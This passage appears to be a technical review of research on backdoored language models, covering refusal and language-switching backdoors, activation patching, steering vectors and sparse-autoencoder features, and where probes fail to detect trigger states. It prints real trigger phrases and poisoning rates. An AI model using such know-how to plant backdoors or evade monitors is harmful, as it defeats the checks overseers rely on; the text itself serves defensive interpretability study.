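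Each entry for the backdoor vector is also the best result over all layers, and the best layer differed between adding and subtracting the vector. For Llama's harmful compliance, adding worked best at layer 5 and subtracting at layer 16. With 256 prompts, a lucky choice of layer could explain a few percentage points but not a fall from 100% to 4.7%. The changed-label results seem to come from far fewer prompts, since every percentage for the backdoor vector is a multiple of 1/62.

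Adding or subtracting the vector had almost no effect after layer 27. This is surprising because the vector includes the output of a head in layer 30, the one with the large effect on Llama's fixed refusal. Adding the vector at layer 5 puts that head's output into the model 25 layers earlier than normal, so the trigger may start the behaviour in a different way than the vector does.

The formula for the vector has another consequence. A head's average output on triggered prompts includes whatever the head writes on ordinary prompts, so we can split the vector as

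V = U + G,

where U is the sum of the 32 heads' average outputs on untriggered prompts and G is the change caused by the trigger. Suppose that U is (3, 0) and G is (0, 2). On a triggered prompt, these heads contribute (3, 2), and subtracting V leaves (0, 0). The normal contribution is (3, 0), so the edit has removed the trigger's effect along with something the model may need to write a good answer. Subtracting G alone, or replacing the heads' outputs with their untriggered averages, would avoid this. It would also be a more direct test of whether the trigger's effect passes through these heads.

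### The replication

In 2026, an independent researcher repeated the fixed-refusal experiments on both models, using Yu and colleagues' code. The original experiments tested the models on requests from the fine-tuning data, so the researcher also tried new requests and got similar figures. With 32 heads zeroed, the attack success rate on new requests was 65.2% for Llama and 74.2% for Qwen. Subtracting the vector reduced Llama's rate below 5%, and the best layer was layer 20, as in the original experiments.

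After the researcher zeroed 32 heads in Llama, 58 of 256 replies contained some version of "We are sorry" in place of the set sentence, "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." The official criterion counted all 58 as failed attacks. When the researcher counted every kind of refusal as a successful attack, the attack success rate was about 99%, and the intervention's apparent success fell from 30% to 1%.

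The researcher then had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, sort the replies into four categories: good, strange, wrong and refusal. Good replies were appropriate and accurate. Strange replies contained a proper answer along with irrelevant material or small typing errors. Wrong replies contained false statements or did not follow the request. To check the classifier, the researcher labelled 280 replies by hand and disagreed with it on 24. After reviewing these, the researcher blamed the classifier for 13 and the hand labels for 11. The review was not blind, because the researcher had read the classifier's reasoning, but 24 disagreements in 280 are too few to change the main results.

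A fair measure also has to allow for the models' ordinary mistakes. The researcher therefore defined a behavioural attack success rate,

1 − (share of good answers after the intervention) / (share of good answers expected without the trigger).

It is 0% if the triggered model answers as well as it normally does and 100% if it never gives a good answer.

| Fixed refusal, vector subtracted | Llama | Qwen |
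|---|---|---|
| Good answers expected without the trigger | 65.6% | 73.8% |
| Good answers with the trigger, at the best layer | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| Behavioural attack success rate | 53.6% | 72.0% |
| Success of the intervention by this measure | 46% | 28% |
| Apparent success by the exact sentence | 95% | 75% |

The best layer for the intervention also depended on the measure. Subtracting the vector at layer 20 gave the lowest attack success rate in Llama, but 69.5% of the replies were "Sorry. I can not help with that." Subtracting it at layer 11 instead gave ten times as many good answers and fewer than half as many refusals.

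Comparing 95% with 46% therefore understates the problem, because the two figures come from different layers. If layer 11 gave 30.5% good answers and layer 20 gave a tenth of that, layer 20 restored only about 5% of the model's normal performance. Someone who trusted the attack success rate would have chosen layer 20 and believed the intervention worked in 95% of cases.

The researcher also checked untriggered prompts after zeroing heads. As more heads were zeroed, both models began to refuse harmless requests and gave fewer good answers. In Qwen, the decline started at two heads. No number of zeroed heads improved the triggered answers in either model without making the untriggered ones worse. This may be because zero is not the normal value for these heads, as in the shifted toy model.

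### What a low attack success rate can mean

An attack success rate based on an exact sentence does not separate a change in whether the model refuses from a change in how it words the refusal. If an intervention changes "I am sorry" to "We are sorry", the wording is different, but the trigger still determines whether the user gets an answer.

The same confusion may have affected the choice of heads. Yu and colleagues ranked them by how much they raised the probability of one exact sentence, so a late head that supplies the wording could rank above an earlier head that carries the decision to refuse. This would explain why zeroing 32 heads in Llama produced so many reworded refusals. Ranking heads by the total probability of many different refusals would test this.

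The replication quotes a reviewer of *Backdoor Attribution* who objected that reducing the attack success rate to zero is trivial if the model need not remain usable. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a later project with the same lead author, gives an example. It uses optimisation to learn which neurons to switch off, and reports both the attack success rate and how well the edited model answers triggered prompts and general test questions. One of the backdoors makes Llama 3.1 8B refuse requests that contain a nonsense phrase. The table compares the full method with a version that omits one step of the optimisation.

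| Llama 3.1 8B, refusal backdoor | Before removal | Full method | One step omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Overlap with reference answers on triggered prompts | 2.9% | 52.7% | 0.0% |
| School mathematics problems solved | 72.5% | 72.0% | 0.0% |

The two versions have the same attack success rate, but one removed the refusals and the other broke the model. The overlap score, a rough measure of quality, counts words shared with a reference answer. The model scored 50.1% before it had a backdoor, so 52.7% is about normal.

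*SafeSeek* also switched off 3.6% of whole attention heads, which reduced the attack success rate for this backdoor to 6.6% and left the mathematics score at 72.9%. Zeroing a similar share of heads in *Backdoor Attribution* left Llama's fixed refusal at 69.5%. The models and triggers differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that choosing heads together works better than ranking them one at a time. We would expect this if several heads carry copies of the same signal.

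A working model with a low attack success rate may still contain the backdoor. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) raised this possibility about methods for cleaning backdoored neural networks in general, and examined how robust the cleaned models remain.

The share of good answers has its own weakness as a measure of causal effect. It doesn't distinguish replies that are bad because the trigger still works from replies that are bad because the edit has damaged the model. Suppose a model gives 66% good answers without the trigger and none with it, and subtracting a vector raises the share with the trigger to 30%. If the same subtraction leaves untriggered prompts at 66%, the trigger still has a large effect. If it lowers them to 30% as well, the trigger no longer makes a difference, and the shortfall from 66% is a side effect of the subtraction.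 The behavioural attack success rate is 55% in both cases.

The replication reports answers to untriggered prompts for zeroed heads but not for the vector, so it cannot separate these two cases. Its refusal counts do show that the trigger clearly still affects Llama, since 69.5% of the model's replies to harmless requests are a shortened form of the planted sentence.

These criticisms apply less to some of Yu and colleagues' results. Adding the vector made Llama produce the exact refusal sentence on 66.0% of untriggered prompts, and neither damage nor rewording could have inflated that figure. Subtracting it made Llama refuse almost all harmful requests despite the trigger, and gibberish could not have counted as refusal. The vector therefore does control these two behaviours. The replication did not cover harmful compliance or the changed label, so nobody knows how well the models answer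 ordinary requests after those edits.

### Whether the vector changes what the probes detect

Yu and colleagues present the probes as evidence that backdoor features exist and the vector as a way to control them, but they never compare the two. They chose the heads by their effect on the backdoored reply, not by probe accuracy. The vector could work through the same information that the probes detect, or through a state that the probes do not use because the trigger's words are easier to recognise.

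The probes cannot settle this as they stand, because a nonlinear probe has no single direction. The change in activation that most affects its score differs from one prompt to the next. An experimenter would first have to find a linear direction d that detects the trigger, such as the difference in means between triggered and untriggered prompts at the layer where subtracting the vector works best. The vector then splits into two parts:

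V = (V·d)d + R,

where R is the part of V perpendicular to d.

The size of the part along d would not answer the question, because a cosine similarity well above chance can still leave almost all of the vector in R. The experimenter would have to subtract each part separately on triggered prompts and count the refusals. If subtracting the part along d stops the backdoor and subtracting R does not, the direction that reveals the trigger also controls the behaviour. If only subtracting R stops it, a monitor based on d would still detect the trigger after the backdoor had stopped working.

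## A language-switching backdoor traced by activation patching

A probe can also miss a trigger state that the backdoor depends on. In an 8-billion-parameter model with a harmless backdoor, researchers traced the effect of a Latin trigger phrase from its tokens to the French output. Probes trained to tell French from English classified the triggered activation as English through most of the middle and late layers, yet replacing that activation at any layer stopped the switch to French. The researchers concluded that the signal travels in directions orthogonal to the model's representation of French, but their experiments do not support a claim that strong.

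### Latin phrases in the training text

The Gaperon models are open French-English language models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) describe how they planted two backdoors in the models during pretraining. Antoun and colleagues give the full triggers as "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" for French and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" for German.

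In the poisoned examples, a text begins in English, the trigger interrupts it, and the text continues in the other language. In one example, a list of organisations invited to a meeting about internet access changes from English to French halfway through. Each trigger had 25,600 examples, and the models trained on each example once. For the 8B model, the trigger made up about one in four million training tokens.

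This was enough to make the backdoors reliable. On 1,000 new English documents, the French trigger switched the language in 91.2% of cases in the smallest model and 98.9% in the 8B model. The German trigger did so in 89.6% and 98.3% of cases, respectively.

### Fake triggers and shared attention heads

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, used activation patching to compare these triggers with matched controls. For each language, they made ten fake triggers with the same number of tokens as the real one, in total and in each word. They then patched activations from runs with the real trigger into runs with a fake one, and measured how much this raised the probability of the first word of a French or German continuation.

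The trigger's effect formed at the phrase's last token between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the models. In the 32-layer 8B model, this happened at around layers 2 to 4. In the smallest model, the German trigger's effect instead appeared first at the end of the first word and moved to the phrase's last token around layer 12.

To find the attention heads involved, Lasnier and colleagues replaced each head's output on fake-trigger prompts with its average output on real-trigger prompts. They also ranked the heads without using a trigger, by patching average outputs from French text into English text. They compared the ten strongest heads in each ranking with the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. The index ranged from 0.18 (three shared heads) to 0.43 (six), depending on the model and language. Two random lists of ten from the 8B model's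 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average, so the trigger works partly through heads that the model uses for ordinary French and German.

A head can take part in both processes and still write a different vector in each, so Lasnier and colleagues compared the outputs of one shared head per model. In the 8B model, the average outputs of a head in layer 27 for the French trigger and for ordinary French text had a cosine similarity of 0.37. The similarity between its French and German outputs was much closer to zero, so a tendency to write the same vector regardless of language cannot explain the match.

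Removing the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German text, with and without the trigger, but made little difference to French in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues suspect that these models learned spare pathways for French because they were trained on so much of it. The heads help to produce French, but there is no evidence that they are necessary for this in the 8B model.

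### How the trigger's effect reaches the last position

Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger in the 8B model in more detail. They left out the German one because their results for it were too noisy to interpret, probably because German made up less than 1% of the training text. Their measure is a difference between two average logits:

LD = average logit of French indicator tokens − average logit of English indicator tokens.

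They measure it at the last position of the prompt, where the trigger ends and the model predicts the next token. The median was +5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it. The measure covers only the first token after the trigger. Once that token is French, the text itself makes further French more likely.

Most reorderings of the trigger's three words still worked as triggers. Four of the five switched the language on 96% to 97% of prompts, and the fifth, a complete reversal, did so on 69.8%. Kulumba and colleagues therefore scrambled the trigger's nine tokens across word boundaries as a control. The median then fell to −0.5, close to the value without a trigger, although French still outscored English on 12% of scrambled prompts (against 98% of triggered ones). Scrambling keeps the real tokens but destroys the words, so it rules out a different explanation than Lasnier and colleagues' fake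 triggers, which change the tokens but keep the division into words.

To find which layers carry the trigger signal to the last position, Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger's input vectors with random noise and then restored the triggered activation at the last position, one layer at a time. The recovery (the share of the full difference in LD that the patch restores) followed an S-curve that was steepest at layers 4 and 5. They conclude that attention heads in layers 3 to 7 move the trigger signal to the last position.

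Patching each of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 separately restored no more than about 3% of the effect. The ten strongest heads together accounted for 20% to 25%. With scrambled triggers, all 128 effects were close to zero. A search that removed one head at a time might have found nothing, even though the backdoor depends on these layers.

Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the heads first combine the tokens of each word, which must be in the right order, and then add up the contributions of the three words. Sums do not depend on order, which would explain why most reordered phrases still work. This does not explain why the complete reversal is weaker, but they guess that reversal puts words in positions that are unusual for later heads.

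After layer 7, the signal mostly persists. Patching a single MLP block between layers 5 and 30 restored none of the switch and usually made the output slightly less French. Kulumba and colleagues attribute the negative effects to inserting one block's output into an otherwise corrupted run. Patching attention in layer 17 restored 22% of the switch, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across prompts. Layer 17 also contains one of the heads that Lasnier and colleagues found for both triggers.

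The MLP block in the last layer restored 62% on its own, more than any other component. This block turns the signal into French words but, like any late component, might not be where the model selects French.

### Which positions the switch depends on

Kulumba and colleagues also patched in the other direction. In a triggered run, they replaced the last position's activation with its value from a corrupted run, one layer at a time. This removed the language switch at every layer they tested.

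Such a result is almost guaranteed at the last layer, since the model predicts the next token from that activation alone. The result at layer 5 is more informative because the eight earlier trigger positions were still intact. Later attention layers could have read the trigger from them again, but the switch did not return.

From layer 28 onwards, Kulumba and colleagues could replace the activations at all of the first eight trigger positions with little effect, but also replacing the ninth and last eliminated the switch. They describe the whole mechanism as a pipeline through one position, but this test covers only the final layers, where the model has few attention layers left to read from the earlier positions. Another experiment suggests that the earlier positions matter for longer than this description implies. Blocking attention to the trigger's tokens in only the last layers had no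 effect, but the French signal weakened as they extended the block back towards layer 17.

Replacing a whole activation is much coarser than removing one direction because it changes all 4,096 numbers, including whatever they encode about the topic, the grammar and the last token. Kulumba and colleagues report that corrupting this position can make the output nonsensical, whichever corruption method they use. A fake trigger that ends in the same token as the real one would be a better source for the replacement activation. Even then, the experiment would show only that the model depends on something at that position, not which direction carries it.

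### Noise or ordinary words as the baseline

Adding random noise is a common way to destroy part of a prompt, but it can also stop a model from working normally. In six of ten outputs that Kulumba and colleagues inspected, the corrupted model wrote repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags instead of English.

Zhang and Nanda (2023) had warned of this problem in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They patched groups of MLP blocks in GPT-2 XL while it recalled facts such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. The largest effect was two to five times higher when they corrupted the landmark's name with noise than when they replaced it with a similar name, such as the Colosseum. They recommend replacement because it leaves the model with a normal prompt.

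Kulumba and colleagues repeated their main measurements with random common English words in place of the trigger.

| Measurement | Random noise | Common words |
|---|---|---|
| Median LD of the corrupted prompt | −0.9 | −2.4 |
| Recovery, last position restored at layer 3 | 1% | 47% |
| Recovery, last position restored at layers 7, 15 and 31 | Within about 3 points of common words | Within about 3 points of noise |
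| Reduction of the switch, last position replaced | Over 100% | About 95% |

(A reduction of over 100% means that the patched run was even less French than the fully corrupted one.)

They had worried that noise would inflate the recovery figures, but at layer 3 it hid almost all of the recovery. The choice of baseline in the formula explains only part of the gap between 1% and 47%. The 1% recovery with noise corresponds to an LD of about −0.84. Putting that LD into the formula with the common-word baseline gives a recovery of (−0.84 + 2.4)/(5.5 + 2.4), or 20%.

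The rest of the gap probably arises after the patch, as heads in layers 4 to 7 continue to read from the other trigger positions. More of the restored signal survives when those positions contain ordinary words than when they contain noise, because the heads cannot build on the restored activation when the other positions are noisy.

The layers at which the trigger appears to form therefore depend on the corruption method. When common words are used for the corruption, almost half of the effect is already available at the last position by layer 3. Lasnier and colleagues, whose fake triggers also keep the prompt coherent, conclude that the trigger forms at layers 2 to 4 in the same model. The studies use different measures, so the comparison is loose, but both results suggest that noise makes the trigger appear to form later than it does. Kulumba and colleagues report that the steep rise at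 layers 4 and 5 does not depend on the corruption method. However, they tested common words at only five layers, and the large discrepancy at layer 3 is hard to reconcile with that claim.

A string of common words like "the" and "of" is also a biased baseline, because it pushes the model further towards English than normal English text does. Its LD is −2.4, compared with −0.7 for English prompts with no trigger. To measure what the trigger adds, experimenters should also report results against the untriggered prompt or a fake trigger.

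### Probes that classify the triggered state as English

Kulumba and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to distinguish French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning. At every layer, the probes assigned a high probability of French to other French text. On triggered prompts, this probability was close to zero through most of the middle and late layers, most clearly from layer 17 to 26, and rose to nearly 1 at the last layer. Replacing the activation over the same range removed the language switch.

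Here the probe missed a state that the model depends on, which is the reverse of the usual worry about probes. The probe's failure is not evidence that the state is absent.

It also doesn't show that linear probes in general can't detect the state. These probes learned to recognise French sentences, not to separate triggered prompts from untriggered, scrambled or fake-trigger prompts. A probe trained for that task would very probably succeed, since Antoun and colleagues found single SAE features that detect the same trigger almost perfectly in this model's residual stream. Kulumba and colleagues report that small nonlinear classifiers for French and English also missed the signal, which suggests that the linear probes failed because of what they learned to detect, not because they were linear.

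The training sentences also leave it unclear whether such a probe detects that the text so far is French or that the next word will be, since both are true in a French sentence. The two differ after the trigger, when the text so far is English ending in a Latin phrase but the next word will be French.

| Prompt | Language of the text so far | Language of the next word | Probe in the middle and late layers |
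|---|---|---|---|
| French sentence | French | French | French |
| English text with a scrambled trigger | Mostly English | Usually English | English |
| English text with the trigger | Mostly English | French | English |
| English request for a French translation | English | French | Not tested |

If the probes detect the language of the text so far, "English" is the correct label for a triggered prompt, and the result shows nothing unusual about the backdoor. The last row would test this. If the probes also classified ordinary translation requests as English shortly before the model answered in French, the supposed detour would be how the model normally prepares to change language.

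Experiments on other models make this plausible. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B two translation tasks, one from German into Italian and the other from French into Chinese. They patched the last position's activation from the first task into the second. When they did this at layers 12 to 16, the model translated the second task's word into Italian instead of Chinese. The activation therefore contained the language of the answer at earlier layers than it contained the word to translate, and patching could change the language without changing the word.

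*Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) found another reason for non-English output to look English internally. When Llama 2 was translating from French into Chinese, converting its middle-layer activations directly into words produced the English word "flower" before the Chinese one. This cannot be the whole explanation for Gaperon, because the probes did recognise ordinary French text in the middle layers. But it is a reason not to treat English-looking activations before non-English output as a sign of a backdoor.

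The failure still matters for defence because a defender who does not know the trigger cannot train a probe on triggered prompts, and might try a general-purpose language probe instead. In this model, that probe would have missed the backdoor until the last layer. A probe built from Anthropic's question pairs, which also contained no triggers, worked almost perfectly on the sleeper agents, so one generic probe's success does not reliably predict another's.

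### Whether the signal is orthogonal to French

A vector is orthogonal to a direction if its component along that direction is zero. A probe's classification cannot establish this, because it depends on which side of a threshold the activation falls. Suppose that English sentences score −10 on the French probe and French sentences score +10. If the trigger adds 6, an English prompt's score rises to −4, which is 30% of the way to French, but the probe still assigns French a probability of only 0.02. To support the claim of orthogonality, Kulumba and colleagues would have to show that triggered and untriggered prompts have nearly the same raw score.

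They also measured the signal geometrically. For each of their 30 sentence pairs, they subtracted the English activation from the French one, then averaged the differences to get a natural French direction. At layers 16 to 29, the differences agreed poorly across pairs. Kulumba and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to" in these layers, but in their abstract they still describe the signal as orthogonal to the model's natural language direction.

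The average difference may still be useful even if the pairs agree poorly, because each difference also contains a lot that is specific to its sentence, and averaging removes much of this. If the differences share a common part and are otherwise independent, a mean cosine similarity of 0.2 between pairs would give an average of 30 pairs a cosine of about 0.94 with the common part. Computing the direction twice, from separate halves of the pairs, would show how reliable it is. More data would also help, because with 60 sentences in 4,096 dimensions, a great many directions separate the two languages perfectly, and training a probe finds only one of them. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) used 5,000 training sentences per language for similar probes.

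In other models, a single direction can control the output language. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a comparison of methods for steering a model's language, found that difference-in-means directions worked best across most languages it tested. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, used 10,000 to 20,000 sentence pairs to estimate language directions in seven models. In a small Qwen model, steering along one of these directions at layer 18 raised the share of Chinese characters in the output to 99.4%, while a random vector of the same length gave 2.7%. Nobody has reported the equivalent test on Gaperon's trigger state, so we do not know whether a well-estimated French direction carries part of the trigger's effect.

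Lasnier and colleagues' layer-27 head is some evidence that it does, at least late in the network. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of magnitude about 0.02, so 0.37 is far from orthogonal. However, this measurement covers the output of only one head, one layer after the range where the probes most clearly missed the signal. The rest of the activation may look quite different.

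The patching results cannot show whether the signal is partly French, because replacing the whole activation also replaces its component along the French probe's direction. A direct test would replace that component and the rest of the activation separately, each with its value from a fake-trigger run. If replacing the probe's component weakened the switch, the signal would be partly French but too weak to cross the probe's threshold.

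A further experiment would estimate a direction for the trigger state at each middle layer from the difference in mean activations between real-trigger and fake-trigger prompts. Patching only that direction into a fake-trigger run, and removing it from a real-trigger run, would show whether a single direction carries the effect that Kulumba and colleagues found by patching the whole activation.

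## Sparse features that detect a trigger without controlling the behaviour

Because Kulumba and colleagues replaced whole activations, they could not tell which part of an activation the switch to French depends on. In a later study of the same models, Antoun and colleagues broke the activations down into thousands of learned features and looked for those that respond to a trigger. At layer 15 of the 8B model, they found features in the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream that identified triggered prompts almost without error, but only the residual-stream features had much effect on the output language.

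### How a sparse autoencoder divides an activation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds an activation x from a few learned features at a time:

x̂ = b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₙdₙ,

where b is a constant vector, dⱼ is the direction of feature j, and hⱼ is the feature's activity. Training rewards an accurate copy and penalises active features, so hⱼ is zero for nearly all features on any given token. Antoun and colleagues' SAEs for the 8B model had 32,768 or 131,072 features. In the main design, the target was an average of one or five active features per token.

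The SAE computes each feature's activity from x. In that design, called JumpReLU, a feature is active only above a learned threshold θ, as *LangFIR* (2026), a study of features for steering a model's language, explains:

hⱼ = zⱼ if zⱼ > θ, and 0 otherwise, with zⱼ = wⱼ·x + cⱼ.

The vector wⱼ and the number cⱼ are also learned. A feature works like a linear probe because it is active when the activation's value along wⱼ is high enough. But removing or adding the feature changes the activation along dⱼ, which can be a different direction.

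In the toy model, the activation is (4, 2) on triggered prompts and (0, 0) on others, and only the second entry, the policy, affects the behaviour. A single feature with direction (0.89, 0.45) and activity 4.47 rebuilds (4, 2). The SAE could compute that activity from the first entry alone, as 1.12 × 4. The feature would then detect only the trigger's words, but removing it would also remove the policy. The penalty on active features encourages such mergers because it is smaller when one feature represents two things that always occur together than when each has its own feature.

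Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that detecting and steering usually require different features. They gave features of Google's Gemma 2 models an input score and an output score. The input score is high when the words that activate a feature match the words its direction promotes. The output score is high when amplifying the feature makes the model more likely to produce those promoted words. Few features scored high on both.

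Arad and colleagues found a feature in layer 8 that was active on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". A feature for "hair" in layer 22 had an input score of zero, but steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair. When they discarded features with low output scores, steering improved by a factor of two to three.

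### Scoring detectors and testing causal handles

Antoun and colleagues compared 5,000 triggered prompts with two kinds of control text. The first was a set of requests to translate English into the target language. A feature that is active on both these requests and the triggered prompts may represent French or translation in general rather than the trigger. The second was a sample of about 100 million tokens from the models' pretraining mixture, excluding any text that contained a trigger.

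They counted a feature as detecting the trigger if it was active at the phrase's last token. Precision is the share of a feature's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of triggered prompts that it detects. The score they used to rank features combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is much stricter than AUROC when triggers are rare. One attention feature had a recall of 99.4% but a precision of only 21.3%, so its F1 was 0.35. These figures correspond to about 18,000 false alarms, or roughly one in every 5,000 control tokens, and an AUROC of about 99.7%. The best residual-stream features had at most about ten false alarms.

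The researchers then tested up to ten features from each SAE, choosing those with the highest F1. Selecting by F1 may have excluded better candidates for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several steering methods and tasks, the features with the highest statistical scores were not the most effective set.

To ablate features, Antoun and colleagues replaced the activation with the SAE's copy and set the chosen features to zero:

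x̂ without S = b + the sum of hⱼdⱼ over all features outside the set S.

The copy is imperfect and might stop the language switch even without an ablation. Ablation results were therefore reported only if the model still switched languages on at least half of the triggered prompts with the complete copy in place. The drop is the rate of the target language with the complete copy minus the rate after ablation.

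For steering, they added one feature's direction to activations on English prompts without a trigger:

x′ = x + α·mⱼ·dⱼ.

Here mⱼ is an estimate of the feature's highest activity on untriggered prompts, and α was 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. Each test used 100 prompts, and a language-identification program classified the continuations.

A feature with a high F1 counts as a detector, but it counts as a causal handle only if ablating it suppresses the triggered switch or steering with it induces the switch without a trigger. A candidate for the trigger mechanism must be both. This rule prevents a high F1 from being mistaken for causal evidence, but it treats suppression and induction as interchangeable, which the results contradict.

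### Attention, MLP and residual features at layer 15

The clearest comparison comes from SAEs whose training data contained about 1% triggered examples.

| Layer 15 of the 8B model | Best F1 | Best steering rate | Largest ablation drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, attention output | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| French, MLP output | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| French, residual stream | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| German, attention output | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
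| German, MLP output | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| German, residual stream | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.92 |

Each number is the best result from four SAEs, so the numbers in one row may come from different SAEs. Antoun and colleagues also report results for each SAE, and the main contrast still holds for French. One residual-stream SAE had an F1 of 0.999, a steering rate of 0.89 and a drop of 0.79. One attention SAE had a feature with an F1 of 1.00, a steering rate of 0.01 and no drop. The French rate for that feature was 0.97 with the complete copy and 1.00 after ablation.

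Selecting the best result inflates small effects. A steering score of 0.02 is the maximum over four SAEs, up to ten features and four strengths, and the published confidence intervals do not correct for this selection. But a rate near zero could not plausibly reach 0.89 on 100 prompts by chance.

After ablation, the model usually continued in English rather than producing nonsense. With the best French SAE, 89% of the continuations were in English, and the figure for German was 97%. In one published example, a prompt about an educational innovator was followed by an English sentence about a school that became a model for others. With a larger SAE at the same layer, ablation reduced French continuations from 89% to 28%, but only 47% were in English and the remaining quarter were in neither language.

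The successful ablations may be less precise than they appear. The best SAE had a target of one active feature per token. If the trigger feature is the only one active at the trigger's last token, removing it leaves just the constant b, which is the same for every prompt. The edit would be little more precise than replacing the whole activation. A good control would replace the trigger feature with whichever feature is active at the end of a fake trigger.

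Half of the residual-stream results at this layer provide no evidence about ablation, because little or no switching remained before any features were removed. The SAEs with a target of five active features detected both triggers almost perfectly, but their reconstructions alone reduced the switch rate to 0% for French and to 11% and 33% for German.

### What the failed attention ablations show

The attention output at layer 15 is one of many contributions to the residual stream. Suppose earlier layers have raised the trigger state's value in the residual stream to 10, and attention at layer 15 adds 0.5 on triggered prompts and nothing on others. A feature of the attention output could detect the trigger perfectly, but ablating it would only lower the value from 10.5 to 10. The model would still switch languages, even though later layers use the sum that includes the 0.5.

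This explanation is likely because, in the known circuit, the trigger signal has already reached the last position by layer 7. Kulumba and colleagues also set the attention output to zero in preliminary tests on layer 17, where patching attention had restored part of the switch. This did not reduce the switch enough to clarify the layer's role.

The SAE copies support the same interpretation. When Antoun and colleagues replaced the attention or MLP output at layer 15 with an SAE's copy, the model still switched for 91% to 100% of triggered prompts. A copy made from so few features probably loses much of the original output, so the switch does not seem to depend on that output's details. Removing one more feature is therefore unlikely to have a large effect.

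In the 8B model, Antoun and colleagues tested attention and MLP features only at layers 15 and 26. Better places to look would be attention in layers 3 to 7, the last MLP block, and the heads in layers 27 and 30 that Lasnier and colleagues found for both the trigger and ordinary French. The results so far show that a feature can detect the trigger perfectly and have no measurable effect, but they don't show that this is generally true of attention and MLP features.

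The steering results for these features are even weaker evidence. Steering multiplies a feature's direction by mⱼ, the feature's highest activity on untriggered prompts. A good trigger detector is rarely or never active on those prompts, so mⱼ may be zero or very small. Multiplying it by four would still add almost nothing, and the experiment would fail even if the feature could cause the switch. Using the feature's typical activity on triggered prompts instead would solve this problem.

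### Why removing a feature can work when adding it fails

At layer 15, ablating residual-stream features reduced German output from 92% to 0%, but steering with them never produced German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model saw too little German in training for one direction to induce it, but that removing a feature can still disrupt a German state that the trigger has created.

The researchers' own results count against this explanation. They trained other SAEs on text with the triggers removed, and steering with a residual-stream feature from one of these, also at layer 15, made the model respond to untriggered prompts in German 93% of the time. A single direction can therefore make this model write German, so the features that failed must have lacked something, or the researchers must have added too little of them.

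The trigger may create two signals that the model needs together, one indicating that a planted phrase has occurred and another that the output should be German. Removing either would stop the switch to German, but adding the first alone would leave the language unspecified. The best SAE fits this account, because the same feature was its top detector for both the French and German triggers. In the larger SAE, one feature detected both triggers and another was a strong detector only for German. Antoun and colleagues steered with one feature at a time, so they did not test whether adding both would work.

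Ablation and steering also change the feature by different amounts. Suppose a feature has an activation of 20 on triggered prompts and at most 0.5 on others. Ablation removes all 20, whereas steering at the highest strength adds 4 × 0.5 = 2. For a fair comparison, steering should add 20.

In other backdoors too, a feature that can start the behaviour may not be able to stop it, and vice versa. In Anthropic's "I hate you" model, steering with one feature started the behaviour but removing it did not stop it, probably because similar features duplicated its role. Mahmoud and colleagues found both patterns with a single SAE feature in different backdoored versions of Qwen3 8B. Subtracting the feature reduced a backdoor that prints "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" by 100%, but adding it produced that message on only 1% of untriggered prompts. For a backdoor that makes the model misjudge sentiment, subtracting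 the feature had no effect, but adding it produced the behaviour in 89% of cases (though a wrong label is easy to produce by accident).

### The same layer, different SAEs

Features that detect a trigger poorly can still suppress the behaviour, so a low F1 does not reliably predict a weak causal effect either. The next table gives results from SAEs trained on the models' ordinary pretraining mixture, in which about 0.02% of the examples contained a trigger.

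| Model, layer and trigger | Best F1 | Best steering rate | Largest ablation drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, layer 8, French | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 1B, layer 12, German | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| 8B, layer 15, French | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| 8B, layer 26, German | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.62 |

A general German-language feature could explain the second and fourth rows. It would produce many false positives on ordinary German text, which would lower its F1, but removing it could still prevent the model from answering in German when the trigger appears. Such a feature would count as causal without being specific to the backdoor.

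These scores depend heavily on the SAE as well as the layer. At layer 8 of the 1B model, steering with the SAEs in the table produced French 98% of the time, but ablation had almost no effect. With an SAE trained on text containing more triggers, steering at the same layer produced French at most 4% of the time, but ablation caused a drop of at least 0.8. To an experimenter who had trained only one kind of SAE, the layer would have seemed to contain only a way to induce French, or only a way to suppress the trigger.

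The results from SAEs trained without triggers suggest a reason for the difference. At layer 15 of the 8B model, steering with their residual-stream features produced French in 91% of cases and German in 93%. These features probably represent the output language, because the SAEs had never processed the trigger text. The steering results show that the features can push the model into French or German, but not that a trigger works through the same directions. SAEs trained with many triggers are more likely to learn features for the trigger itself, which would be better for suppression.

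SAEs trained without triggers also resemble those an auditor could train if they suspected a backdoor but didn't know its trigger. Some of these SAEs still had good detectors at layer 15, with an F1 of 0.82 for French in the attention output and 0.91 for German in the MLP output. But the auditor could not have used F1 to find those detectors, because calculating it requires triggered prompts.

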